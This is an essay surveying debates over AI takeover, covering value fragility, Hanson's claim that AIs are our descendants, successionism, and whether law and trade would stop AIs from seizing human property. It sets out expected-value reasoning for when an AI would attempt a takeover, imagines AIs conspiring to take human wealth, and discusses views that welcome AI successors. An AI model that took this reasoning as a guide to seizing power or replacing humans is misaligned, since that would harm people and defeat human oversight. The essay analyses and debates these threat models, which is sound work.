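Suppose an AI scores its own ideal future at 100 and a failed takeover at 0, and thinks an attempt has a 60% chance of success. The attempt then has an expected score of 60. If the AI scores a future run by humans at 5, because value is fragile and its values differ from ours, it will attempt a takeover. If it scores that future at 80, because its values overlap with ours or because a small share of resources nearly satisfies it, it won't attempt one.

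Fragility matters much less when takeover is easy. With a 99% chance of success, an attempt is worth 99, so even an AI that scored the human future at 98 would try, unless it objected to taking over as such. An AI with nearly perfect values might reason the same way and become a kind of benevolent dictator. The claim that an overwhelmingly powerful AI would take over therefore doesn't depend on value being fragile, though fragility is important to the claim that the takeover would turn out badly.

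### Whether human values are fragile relative to each other

The argument from extremal Goodhart applies to humans as well as to AI. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would endorse two of Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures, one without boredom and one in which people live among illusions. If these friends still endorsed those futures after reflection, they would in effect be paperclip maximizers relative to Yudkowsky.

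Other human differences look just as dangerous when one imagines people having full power to act on them. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would fill the universe with bliss. A negative utilitarian, who wants as little suffering as possible, would be content for it to be empty, even though the two read the same books and comment on the same blogs. Two classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best and each regard the other's universe as a waste. Egoists conflict even if they are psychologically identical, because each wants good things for themselves.

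Humans share bodies, genes and ways of thinking, so one might expect them to agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith considers this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Soares expects the first AIs to have many conflicting drives, with final goals that depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human drives conflict too. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not values, so an AI that reflects on its values could end up with almost any. If so, it is unclear why humans who reflect would end up agreeing.

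Carlsmith takes the argument to an absurd conclusion. If small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, a person could safely trust only their present self to run the universe. Other people's values differ from theirs, and their own may change within a year because they read a book or fell in love.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith accepts this conclusion, and Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. But anyone who rejects it has to give up or weaken one of the premises, by arguing that reflection brings humans' values close enough together, that value tolerates small differences, or that no one will optimize so hard. Each of these claims may also be true of some AIs.

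This matters for human descendants because our grandchildren's values will differ from ours more than our own values will change by next year. If any difference makes a future worthless, our grandchildren's future is as worthless as the AIs', and no one should prefer it. If moderate differences are tolerable, one has to show that an AI's values differ from ours by more than our grandchildren's will, or in a more damaging way, and not just that they differ.

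Carlsmith notes that we have never relied on our neighbours sharing our values, and have mostly avoided finding out what they would do with absolute power. Courts, elections and the ability to hit back have done much to protect us. He therefore suggests seeing the problem with AI more as one of the balance of power than one of values. He doesn't find this very comforting, since AI may upset the balance, and if everyone with power is indifferent to us, we can expect bad treatment however many of them there are. He thinks people with good values need some real power, as the woman with a fifth of the budget has, but not all of it.

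One reader of the essay applied the argument to population growth. Every new child has slightly different values from ours and reduces our share of the world's power. If that were bad for us, we should wish that there were 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Hardly anyone would be better off there, because other people also produce food, medicine and films. The reader thought that adding AIs might be similar, unless they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. That exception covers the cases that worry Yudkowsky most, so the example is a better reply to a general fear of different values than to his particular forecast.

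### Grace's doubts about learned values

Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), accepted that neither of two ways of giving an AI values would get them exactly right, but she doubted that even the slightest error would lose everything. She thought the argument for that relied on a few examples in which someone writes down human values and leaves out something essential, such as consciousness. The argument also depended, in her view, on a fast takeoff, in which one AI takes over the world and keeps its first set of values forever.

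Machine learning leads to different mistakes from writing a list. Someone describing a face in words might easily forget the nostrils. A system that has learned from many photographs might get the ears slightly wrong, but most of the faces it produced would look very much like faces. Grace guessed that learned values would be off in a similar way, and would destroy much less of the value of the universe than values written as a list.

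In terms of the five goods, she expects a learning system to get some of the weights wrong without dropping any of the goods entirely. This is a good reason to think Yudkowsky's examples aren't typical of modern AI. Systems trained on human writing have been exposed to a great deal about freedom and consciousness, so they are unlikely to omit either by accident.

But her comparison is with what a system normally produces, whereas extremal Goodhart is about what scores highest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates some part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get static-like patterns that no human would recognise. They get recognisable pictures when they add rules that keep the image close to natural ones. A system can therefore produce excellent faces even though the image it scores as most facelike is nonsense. Whether this matters for values depends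 on whether a future AI produces typical outputs, as an image generator does, or searches for the highest score.

Another reply was that no one knows how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Changing "sugar" to "salt" in a recipe changes only one word, but it ruins the cake. Two sets of values that seem close in an AI's internal representation might seem far apart to us, and we might not find out until the AI acted on them. This is a reason to test AIs' values carefully, but it doesn't show that learned values are usually far from ours.

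Grace also asked what would happen if AI spread gradually. People could then modify the systems, give them different jobs or replace them. The outcome would depend on whether people could correct the errors faster than AIs gained influence. If AIs controlled 10% of important decisions and their share doubled every two years, they would control most of them in under five years. A society that needed ten years to notice and fix a bad value would be too late, while one that needed a year would have several chances.

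### How narrow the target is for a very good future

So far the comparison has been with what people today would consider good. Even a future full of contented humans might look poor compared with the best future we could achieve. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, is about this possibility. In the essay, "eutopia" means a future that is close to the best one.

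"No Easy Eutopia" argues that the future could fall far short of eutopia even if we avoid obvious catastrophes, everyone is rich, and people alive today get most of what they want for themselves. If so, we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. If extinction scores 0 and eutopia scores 100, the gamble is worth 60, so those futures must score less than 60. The essay treats this view as not obvious, but concludes that an easy eutopia is unlikely.

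Small flaws in inherited values could lose much of what was possible if value is a product of many factors. Suppose a civilisation has to get ten things right, such as how it treats animals, how it shares out the stars and whether it recognises conscious machines. If it gets each of them 80% right and the scores multiply, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of what was possible. At 95% each, it achieves only about 60%. A single serious failure could also cause a large loss, for example if a happy society of billions depended on the labour of trillions of miserable digital minds.

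This claim differs from Yudkowsky's, though both suggest that the target is small. Forethought grants that such futures could be wonderful in absolute terms. A future that achieved 11% of what was possible might still be millions of times better than the present, while a universe of paperclips would be no better than an empty one. Hanson could accept that our descendants will probably fall far short of the best future without thinking that their lives will be worthless.

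Humans could also miss the narrow target by getting one of the ten things badly wrong, so keeping AIs out of power wouldn't by itself bring people close to the best future. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, the philosopher William MacAskill therefore discusses preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives, governing space and making commitments explicitly temporary. These measures would help whether the bad values belonged to AIs or to people.

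### Hanson's charge that the argument condemns all change

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Hanson objects that the argument for expecting AIs to kill us would also apply to our grandchildren. He raises the same objection to a second argument he finds in the book, that states of mind that feel joyful or have any value are so rare that no particular process of training or selection is likely to produce them.

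Hanson objects that, by that reasoning, any descendants whose values had changed would be joyless too. He adds that if neither we nor they will be happy later, it is hard to see why anyone should care who wins.

Besides doubting that joy is rare, he doubts two other claims that he thinks the argument needs, that we can learn nothing from a mind's training about what it will want later and that people can influence AIs only at the start. He writes that there might instead be a long period in which people respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like. This is close to Grace's view, and both views depend on AI gaining power slowly enough for the rewards to matter.

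One reader objected that the book claims only that the details are unpredictable, such as our preference for ice cream over raw bear fat with honey and salt. Hanson answered that if people could predict the broad features of an AI's values, they could build AIs with broad features they liked. His answer is strong if getting the broad features right is enough, which depends on whether the parts of value add or multiply.

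The best reply from the authors' side, in the comments under the review, compares value to an engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, but not every change to an engine's design breaks it. An engineer who understands the engine can improve it, whereas random changes to the blueprint will break it. Similarly, creatures who love fun can deliberately make other creatures who love fun, but no one should expect fun to survive a process that operates without regard to it.

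This answers the objection that the argument counts against all change, since it doesn't count against well-guided change. But as Hanson has stressed throughout his career, his main examples of human value change were not guided by anyone who understood what was driving it. He replied that the book doesn't discuss changes made with that understanding, and asked whether they were really easier to make in human descendants than in AIs. In a note added to the review, he said he suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares see changes in human values as minor because they consider culture minor compared with DNA.

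The five goods suggest a better way to distinguish human descendants from AIs. Suppose our descendants still value freedom, but only half as much as the other goods. If they control the whole budget, the loss by our standards is about 2% if value is the sum of the goods and 15% if it is the product. If an AI that doesn't value freedom at all controls the budget, the loss is 11% for the sum and 100% for the product. People who grow up with human brains seem more likely to change the weights than to lose a good completely. Many of the changes on Hanson's own list, such as ranking romance above devotion to family, look like changes of weight. So one can fear AIs that lack an essential value without condemning human descendants whose priorities differ from ours.

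The distinction doesn't protect more distant descendants. If each generation valued freedom half as much as the one before, its weight would fall to about a thousandth after ten generations, even though no single generation had done anything drastic. If value is the product, more than 99% of it would be lost. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of value should therefore also worry about unguided change among humans if it keeps going in one direction, as the engine comparison implies.

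## Whether AIs are descendants or rivals

People who would forgive a grandchild's strange values may see no reason to forgive a machine's. Hanson thinks they are mistaken about who their descendants are. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future AIs with human-level abilities will be "literally our descendants". In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even strange ones.
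2. A descendant is any later thing that inherits the features that shape an earlier thing's behaviour, whether through DNA or through culture.
3. AIs are inheriting our culture, and they will pass it on to the AIs they help to build.
4. So future AIs will be our descendants. They don't exist yet, so they aren't rivals who live alongside us.
5. So anyone who fears them for their strangeness is applying to descendants an instinct that evolved for rivals.

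Hanson lists laughter, friendship, music, law and democracy among the things we are teaching AIs to express and value. He remembers people discussing the subject quite differently when he worked on AI. He guesses that recent progress made human-level AI seem real and set off an old fear of powerful strangers.

Even if Hanson is right about where the fear comes from, it could still be justified. A hiker may fear snakes only because her ancestors did, but there may still be a snake on the path. Hanson gives separate reasons for thinking the danger is small, such as that people closely test the AI agents they use. But the argument from descent is meant to counter fear of strangeness itself.

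### What counts as a descendant

Some critics told Hanson that he was using "descendant" as a metaphor, since AIs have no DNA. He replies in a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, that he means it literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, things that tend to cause similar future things with the same tendency spread wherever they can. Those future things are their descendants. A teacher whose pupils copy her habits has descendants in this sense, even if she has no children.

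The definition is broad. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, Hanson says, their movements technically descend from yours, though friction soon ends the lineage. An avalanche lasts a little longer, and a computer virus that copies itself may last longer still, especially if it can alter its copies. A novel that leads other authors to write similar novels also has descendants.

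One reader objected that hardly any evolutionary biologist uses the word "descendant" this way. That is probably true, but Hanson could choose another word and keep his argument. A bigger problem is that if pebbles can be descendants, being a descendant isn't enough to earn our indulgence, since nobody feels obliged to indulge a pebble. Hanson needs to say which descendants deserve it.

He says that the ones most worth indulging inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to reproduce and spread in a broad range of circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards. He doesn't go through particular cases, but a rough attempt might look like this:

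| | Inherits our features | Needs our support | Spares other descendants | Likely to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human child | Genes and much of the culture | For many years | Usually | Yes on Earth, less easily in space |
| Em | Nearly all of one person's mind | At first | Probably, though it may take their jobs | Yes, once copying is cheap |
| Language model | Much of what people have written, but perhaps not their values | Yes, for chips and electricity | Depends on its values and power | As long as someone builds new ones |
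| Paperclip maximizer | Knowledge and tools, but hardly any goals | Until it can supply itself | No | Yes, if it wins |

The child and the em do well by Hanson's standards. The paperclip maximizer might spread further than either, but it would destroy all our other descendants in the process. Hanson can therefore reject it by those same standards, without relying on his view that nothing like it will evolve.

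Language models are difficult to classify. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so in some sense they have inherited a lot of our culture, but a system can learn what people say about friendship without caring about friends. When Hanson told Grace that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* because we made it care, she answered, in Lantz's paraphrase, that it can briefly pretend to care. Hanson replied that its descendants will really care. If he is right, the successors of language models belong near the em in the table; otherwise, they could belong near the paperclip maximizer.

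By Hanson's own criteria, we need to know what an AI wants before we can tell whether it is the kind of descendant worth indulging. The argument that AIs are our descendants was meant to make people less worried about AIs' values, but it can't do that until someone has found out what those values are.

### Genes and culture as separate lineages

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson confuses genetic and cultural inheritance. A priest who teaches 500 pupils and has no children leaves many cultural descendants but no genetic ones, while his brother, who has six children and teaches them nothing, leaves genetic descendants but no cultural ones. In the Quillette essay, Hanson uses "genes" for whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, so ideas count as genes. The post replies that a person has several lineages at once, and that one must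 always specify which of them a descendant belongs to.

AIs will inherit our ideas but not our DNA, so if they displace us, our cultural lineage may do well while our genetic lineage ends. On this view, people who resist AIs aren't making an evolutionary mistake, because lineages normally compete with each other. The post adds that Hanson's definition of descendants would include the gut bacteria we excrete, which no one thinks we should favour over our children.

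Hanson would answer that cultural evolution has driven human change for a very long time, so the cultural lineage matters more. But the two lineages have mostly travelled together. Parents passed on their genes and their language to the same children, and a culture whose people all died usually died with them. In *On Evolved Values*, a post about which values selection will produce in the long run, Hanson himself considers packages of physical and cultural features that selection acts on together. AI could separate the two lineages by letting a culture continue without the people who used to carry it. No parents have had that choice, so we have little historical evidence about whether selection would have favoured those who were content with it.

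There is also a problem with the claim that selection favours indulging descendants. A reader of *On Evolved Values* pointed out that what counts in genetic evolution is inclusive fitness, which includes relatives who don't descend from you. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule makes this exact. Selection favours a gene for helping a relative if

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely they are related. For a child r is 1/2, and for a niece it is 1/4. So if helping costs a woman one child of her own, it must bring her son more than two extra children, or her niece more than four.

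Measured by DNA, an AI's relatedness to us (r) is zero, so under Hamilton's rule no benefit to the AI would be large enough to justify a cost to us. Measured by culture, r might be considerable, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. Either way, the rule predicts more help for closer relatives, less for distant ones, and none once the cost is too high, rather than a strict split between descendants we indulge and rivals we fight.

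### Whether AIs can be both

Hanson supports his view by comparing AIs to space settlers. He thinks it would be confused to stop people from leaving Earth on the grounds that space is so big that its settlers will eventually dominate. Everyone's descendants are still on Earth, so no one's lineage gains from keeping the others out of space. Similarly, he thinks humans occupy a small region in the space of possible minds, and AIs are our descendants spreading into the rest of it.

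He told Grace that if people are allowed to spread out, both sides of nearly any dispute can have more of what they want. Suppose 60% of people on Earth prefer *Star Trek* to *Star Wars*, and settlers in space keep the same tastes. If a million people live in space one day, about 600,000 of them will prefer *Star Trek*, so its fans on Earth have no reason to oppose settling space.

The analogy with settling space works only if both sides' descendants can spread. Hanson allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. But in the space of minds, that exception applies to everyone who cares about their genetic descendants, because human DNA can't spread into computers. It may also apply to some cultures. AIs that learn mostly from English text will carry English ideas further than the ideas of people whose language has 5,000 speakers and few books.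 Those speakers may reasonably see AIs as another culture's descendants rather than their own.

Hanson's claim that AIs aren't rivals also depends on timing. They may not be rivals today, but a thirty-year-old could be competing with them for work, electricity and political influence before she retires. A shopkeeper can reasonably see a planned supermarket as a rival and oppose it before it is built.

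Descendants can also be rivals. A nursing infant benefits from feeding for longer than is good for its mother, who could save her strength for the next baby, so natural selection favors later weaning in the infant and earlier weaning in the mother. Human parents usually hand over power gradually as they age. A father may be proud that his daughter will inherit the farm and still object if she forces him off it at fifty. AIs that arrive while we are healthy and our children are young could be our descendants and still compete with us and our children.

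Hanson's criteria allow for this, since he prefers descendants who do little harm to other descendants. But then he can't dismiss the fear of rivalry as a misunderstanding of what AIs are. Whether AIs will be good descendants, dangerous rivals, or some of each depends on how they behave and how much power they have.

### From what selection favours to what people should do

Even if Hanson is right that selection favours creatures who indulge all their descendants, including artificial ones, it doesn't follow that we should indulge ours. Selection has also favoured egrets that let their older chicks kill the younger ones, but that is no reason for human parents to do the same.

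Hanson needs a premise that links the claim about selection to the claim about what we should do. One possibility is that we already care about our descendants and have overlooked that AIs are among them. We might then come to care about AIs, as a man who loves his grandchildren might come to love one he has just learned about. But several readers of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* said they don't care about descendants in this way. One said that people rarely care about descendants as such, and instead care about particular people they know, and about humanity because of what humans share, such as the capacity for human-like experience. Another argued that biology and tradition have taught us to care about human children but not about AIs, and that calling both "descendants" won't make us care about AIs.

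The other possible argument is Hanson's practical one about cultural drift, that anyone with hopes for the distant future needs descendants who last. AIs may last longer than people. This argument is better because it starts from something many people do want. However, it supports only descendants that carry on what you want to last. Someone who hopes that people will still play music in a thousand years has a reason to favour AIs that love music, but not AIs that don't, even if humans made them and they spread through the galaxy.

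### Carlsmith on prejudice against AIs

Hanson also accuses people who fear AI of treating AIs as outsiders, and says that "hate" and "intolerance" aren't overly strong words for their attitude. Carlsmith examines the charge in the 2024 essay that comes just before "An Even Deeper Atheism". He thinks Hanson has noticed a real tension, because worrying about AI does involve fearing a stranger one doesn't control, but he doubts that this fear is always prejudice.

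He begins by clarifying that Yudkowsky and like-minded people object to what they expect AIs to do, not to the fact that AIs run on silicon. They are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel.

Carlsmith then imagines a man called Bob who, unlike you, likes to murder. If Bob gains power, you are right to protect your babies, and often right to try to control him. We should be careful, because people have long mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones like Bob's, but tolerance has never required anyone to treat Bob like a neighbour who just dresses oddly. Carlsmith says we always have to draw lines somewhere in ethics, since we also need to explain why it is fine to own a laptop but not a slave.

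In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson's charge of favouritism depends on a factual question. People fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to create a worthless future. The extra fear is arbitrary favouritism if both beliefs are false, but at least partly reasonable if either is true. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't done enough to show that AIs will be as safe as humans. He says Hanson moves too quickly from the fact that people will train AIs to fit into the economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours.

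He has more sympathy for the other half of Hanson's case, that future humans may be stranger than we like to think. He suspects Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by us if they reflected. But he grants for the sake of argument that human values will drift until our descendants' world is worthless to us. If so, he says, anyone who cares about the future should want more control over human values as well, whereas Hanson wants less control over AIs.

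Hanson writes in Quillette that by "aligned" AIs people mean AIs that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and you push the boulder towards another button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Carlsmith argues that you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

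This is a good answer for minds that don't exist yet, but a weaker one for a model that a company already runs and keeps retraining. If such a model can have interests of its own, changing what it wants may be something the company does to it, and the boulder example doesn't show when that is acceptable. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have removed the difficulty. He is still uneasy about trying to control the values of future people, and he thinks those who work on AI should take that unease seriously.

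A commenter on the essay found another element in Hanson's complaint, that people who talk about AIs as outsiders also tend to imagine them all on one side. The commenter expected AIs to be just as divided as clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but who don't think of themselves as a group and have no common cause. Someone replied that such division helps only if many of the AIs are reliably on our side.

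### Which part of ourselves should continue

In his May 2023 post "Which Of Your Origins Are You?", Hanson notes that most people absorb the values of their local culture and mix them with the personality they got from their genes. He asks which of these influences a person should embrace and which she should reject as random errors.

A woman from a fishing village might have her father's temper, her grandmother's religion and a love of the sea. At one extreme, she could embrace everything that happened to shape her and want descendants who share all of it, though she would almost certainly be disappointed. At the other extreme, she could see herself as a product of natural selection of both genes and culture, whose one real aim is to keep winning that competition. She would then give up any of these traits as soon as it stopped helping her descendants to spread.

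Few people would choose either extreme, but it is hard to find a principled place to stop between them. Hanson gave Grace the example of someone who might not mind if a favourite song disappears so long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears so long as there is music. Perhaps even music could go, if people enjoyed something else that was complex and took skill. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson said it bothered him that no principle tells us where to stop. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. Her answer seems right, but it doesn't help someone who isn't sure whether she values hip hop in particular or music in general.

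One respondent to the post concluded that the more particular features we insist on preserving, the less we should expect to succeed. The respondent thought most human values are means to other ends, and so was willing to move a little from Yudkowsky's demanding view towards Hanson's.

But the same writer disliked the way both men talk as if AIs must be either entirely our descendants or not at all, when what matters is how much of us they carry on. Mothers are choosy about who fathers their children, and fathers care whether the children they support are their own. Hanson sometimes sounds as though he rejects these instincts, although selection presumably produced them too. The instinct to indulge whatever grows up in the nest can also go badly wrong, as when a reed warbler feeds a young cuckoo that has pushed her own eggs out.

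The response argues that AIs would hardly be our descendants if developers gave them whatever values are easiest to build in, and that AIs with the values of a few influential people would be those people's descendants much more than anyone else's. The writer would prefer Hanson's ems to either kind of AI.

Asking how much AIs will inherit from us is better than asking whether they are descendants or rivals. It fits Hamilton's rule, which treats relatedness as a matter of degree, and Hanson's preference for descendants who inherit more. It also lets two people agree that AIs will inherit a third of what we are but disagree about whether that is enough, because they care about different parts.

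### Others who would accept AI successors

Others besides Hanson could accept a future run by AIs. Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, interviews people about what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence beyond humanity that would deserve to steer the future. Hanson was a guest, and the title of his episode, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, gives his main requirement. He also raised his worry about cultural drift, which implies that our own culture wouldn't stay in power even if AIs were kept out of it.

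Someone can call for a worthy successor without welcoming every successor. In *AI After Us*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) discussed with Faggella whether he is a "successionist" and which kinds of succession to avoid.

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attacks successionism, the belief that AIs should replace humans. He describes two groups who hold this belief or could be led to it. Accelerationists want more intelligence and energy use in the universe, and often say that humans shouldn't resist the fitter species. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness, whoever has it. If AIs could get more pleasure than humans from the same resources, giving all the resources to AIs and none to humans would maximize that sum.

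Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous because they seem kind and, he believes, have more influence in AI companies. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think AIs will be fitter.

Some utilitarians propose a compromise. Hendrycks discusses a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes giving AIs 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. The AIs would give up almost nothing, and humans could be very rich if the resources include other galaxies. Hendrycks replies that no one can control the outcome so precisely, and that a utilitarian who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

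A calculation shows why this might worry people. Suppose a future under human control would contain 10 units of happiness. Letting AIs take over would kill everyone. There would then be a 5% chance of 1,000 units of happiness among the AIs and a 95% chance of none. The expected total is 50, so someone who cares only about that total would let the AIs take over, even though the most likely result is an empty universe.

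But one reader of the essay pointed out that utilitarians who want happy AIs still have to make sure the AIs are happy, and an AI with arbitrary goals has no reason to care about anyone's happiness, including other AIs'. So utilitarians also have a strong reason to be cautious about AI. Another reader thought Hendrycks relied too much on how appalling the conclusion sounds, since slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied about slavery.

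Hendrycks doesn't mention Hanson, who fits neither group well. Hanson reasons about selection as accelerationists do, but he wants people to try to pass on the features they like best rather than simply give way to whatever is fittest.

Hanson differs more sharply from the utilitarians. Suppose we could leave the galaxy either to blissful aliens who have never heard of us or to fairly contented AIs who still argue about Plato. A total utilitarian should choose the aliens, but Hanson's reasoning favours the AIs because they carry something of us forward. Now suppose that the AIs feel nothing at all. To the utilitarian, they would then have no value unless they made someone else happy. Hanson told Grace that he expects future AIs to have real experiences, but also that there isn't much to say about consciousness because no one will ever see physical proof of it. He thought that customers who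 cared whether their AI cooks and chauffeurs were conscious would pay more for conscious ones, perhaps at least 5% more. Grace suspected that customers might prefer the ones without experience. A utilitarian couldn't leave the choice to customers, since nearly all the value of the future would depend on whether the AIs were conscious.

Hanson told Grace that he has a different fear, that humanity might be so afraid of change that it never leaves the solar system and slowly decays there. He would rather have descendants who fill a million galaxies, even if they are very weird by our standards. A utilitarian might make the same choice, but only after asking whether those descendants would be happy.

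In some ways Hanson is closer to the view that Hendrycks recommends and calls Eigenism. Under Eigenism, we should weight our care for others' wellbeing by how closely we are connected to them, so a parent can put her own child first without being indifferent to strangers. Hanson's advice to indulge the descendants who inherit most from us is similar, though he applies it to lineages rather than wellbeing. If sharing a culture counts as a close connection, Eigenism might imply that we should care a good deal about AIs. Hendrycks accepts that AIs may deserve some moral consideration, but he doesn't think any connection we have with them could justify letting them replace us.

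## Whether law and trade make shared values unnecessary

People live peacefully among strangers who don't share their values. In his 2009 essay "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson argued that we could live the same way with robots, by which he meant any AIs. He had just been to a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought their view was too narrow.

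Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. Nearly everyone would look for people they like, a market for their skills, cheap goods and protection from thieves, rather than compare survey answers about values. Someone who retires abroad doesn't even need a market for her skills. She lives on her savings, so whether her neighbours respect her property matters more to her than their religion.

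Hanson thinks that while robots are only about as capable as people, we should want them to be able and law-abiding, because they will be our trading partners. Later, when they are far more capable, we will have little to sell and will be like retirees. He argues that robots will need some law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law protects us, our savings should buy a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich universe.

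Hanson allows for some exceptions. You may dislike newcomers who crowd your hiking trails, and in a democracy you may worry that they will vote to overturn the law. The second exception matters because it means robots need at least one thing in common with us, a reason to keep the law. His argument therefore reduces the number of values they must share with us to very few.

### Three reasons to fear robots, and Hanson's answers

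The following year, the philosopher David Chalmers warned that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, we couldn't expect humans to survive in the long run. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replied that Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond the three usual reasons to fear foreigners.

Hanson thinks people fear robots partly because they inherited a fear of strangers. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so killing an unexpected stranger was probably the safe choice. He thinks this doesn't justify fearing robots, because people have since developed contracts, treaties and courts, which work between parties who can translate each other's languages and predict each other's behaviour.

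Another worry is that richer people may outbid us. If everyone wants a sea view, the descendants of the rich will get the beach. Hanson answers that for many goods, all that matters is how much you have yourself. Where goods are scarce, he says, we should prefer robots that are unlike us, because robots that like mountains won't bid for the beach. As for survival, he says that interest rates have long been high, so modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights stay secure.

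But robots with very different tastes may still need the same resources. A paperclip maximizer has no use for a sea view, but it could use the beach for solar panels. Suppose that investments and land prices both rise by 20% a year, and that a woman spends a quarter of her return, so her savings grow by 15%. After 50 years she has about 1,080 times as much money, but her savings buy only 12% as much land as they did at the start. She can afford almost anything that robots can make, but she may not be able to afford a house unless she bought it early.

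The last reason is war and theft. Hanson admits that they still happen but says they have become much rarer in recent centuries. He credits better ways to make commitments and monitor whether others keep them, and gives little credit to sympathy for distant foreigners. He concludes that we should improve those methods instead of preparing to exterminate robots before they exterminate us. However, countries that keep treaties can usually hurt each other or have allies who can, and retirees among far abler robots might have no such protection.

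### Grace's comparison of trade with shared values

Katja Grace, writing about Hanson's proposal at the time, pointed out that "sharing values" can mean two things. Two people who each want pleasure for themselves have similar values, but neither benefits from the other's values. People who hope to build AIs with human values want something much better, which is for the AIs to want people to be happy. She compared what you gain by trading with the world economy to what you would gain if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing you.

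The difference could be very large. Suppose AIs make the economy produce $100,000 trillion a year, and 8 billion people own 1% of it. Through trade, they would receive $125,000 each. If the AIs wanted above all to benefit people, each person could receive $12.5 million. Trade would leave people comfortable, as Hanson says, but with 1% of the income they could have had.

Grace nevertheless expected law to get more attention than values, and thought this was right. It is hard to tell what a mind much cleverer than yours wants, because it may pursue any goal in ways you wouldn't think of. Checking whether it follows a simple rule is easier. We already treat companies this way. An inspector can check whether a factory gives its workers toilet breaks, but could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. Even if an AI's programmers are sure of its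 values, everyone else has to take their word for it. However, Grace thought the first AI's values would matter most if it were so powerful that nobody but its programmer had any say.

### When a stronger party gains by taking

Grace's other doubt was about whether robots would leave our property alone. At first glance, a stronger party gains by taking someone's property if

V − C > P,

where V is what the property is worth to the taker, C is the cost of taking it, and P is the value of what the owner would otherwise produce for the taker or pay it.

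For example, a bookkeeper owns a field next to a data centre and does the accounts for the firm that runs it. The field is worth $1 million to the firm. Seizing it would cost $700,000 in guards and repairs, and her work will be worth $400,000 over the rest of her career. The firm would gain $300,000 by taking the field but lose $400,000 of work, so it leaves her alone. Ten years later, AIs do the accounts better, and she is worth only $20,000 to the firm, as a customer. Robots can now clear the field for $50,000, so the firm would gain $950,000 by taking it and lose only the $20,000 of her custom.

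Trading with someone who is worse than you at everything can still be profitable if it frees you to do something more valuable. In an online discussion of their article *AI rights for human safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein said that AIs' long-term interest in trading with us would depend partly on whether people keep such a comparative advantage in making some goods. This could keep P above zero, but people are safe only if P stays above V − C. Hanson mentions that when cars arrived, most horses couldn't earn enough to live on.

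Grace (2023) later examined the saying that AIs won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She thought it was broadly wrong to say that we don't trade with ants because we could simply take what they have. Ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning pipes, but we can't ask them to, whereas AIs will be able to talk to us. She added that at some point we will be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, so being able to talk helps only while we have something to offer.

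### Why Grace came to think law might hold

Grace at least partly changed her mind when she noticed that this calculation involves one strong robot and one weak human. Law involves many parties, and most of the powerful ones commit in advance to side with the victim of any attack, so a strong attacker faces a much stronger group. If the firm has a 90% chance of paying a $3 million penalty, its expected penalty is $2.7 million, and the field is no longer worth stealing.

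Only a majority could steal safely, and a majority is hard to assemble in secret. Each new conspirator may report the others, and may be punished for not reporting them. Even a successful theft would make the next one easier, so the thieves would have to worry about becoming the next victims.

One can work out roughly how strong this last deterrent is. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Suppose too that the theft raises by p the chance that any given AI later loses everything. An AI's expected wealth is then

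(1 − p) ÷ (1 − h)

times what it was before, so it gains only if p is smaller than h. If humans own 2%, a 3% risk of being next is enough to put the AIs off. This suggests that a small human share may be safer than a large one, because there is less to gain by taking it.

The day after his 2009 essay, Hanson relied on the same deterrent in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, which he wrote for commenters who feared extermination. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he argued, but blond people might be next, and short people also have tall friends.

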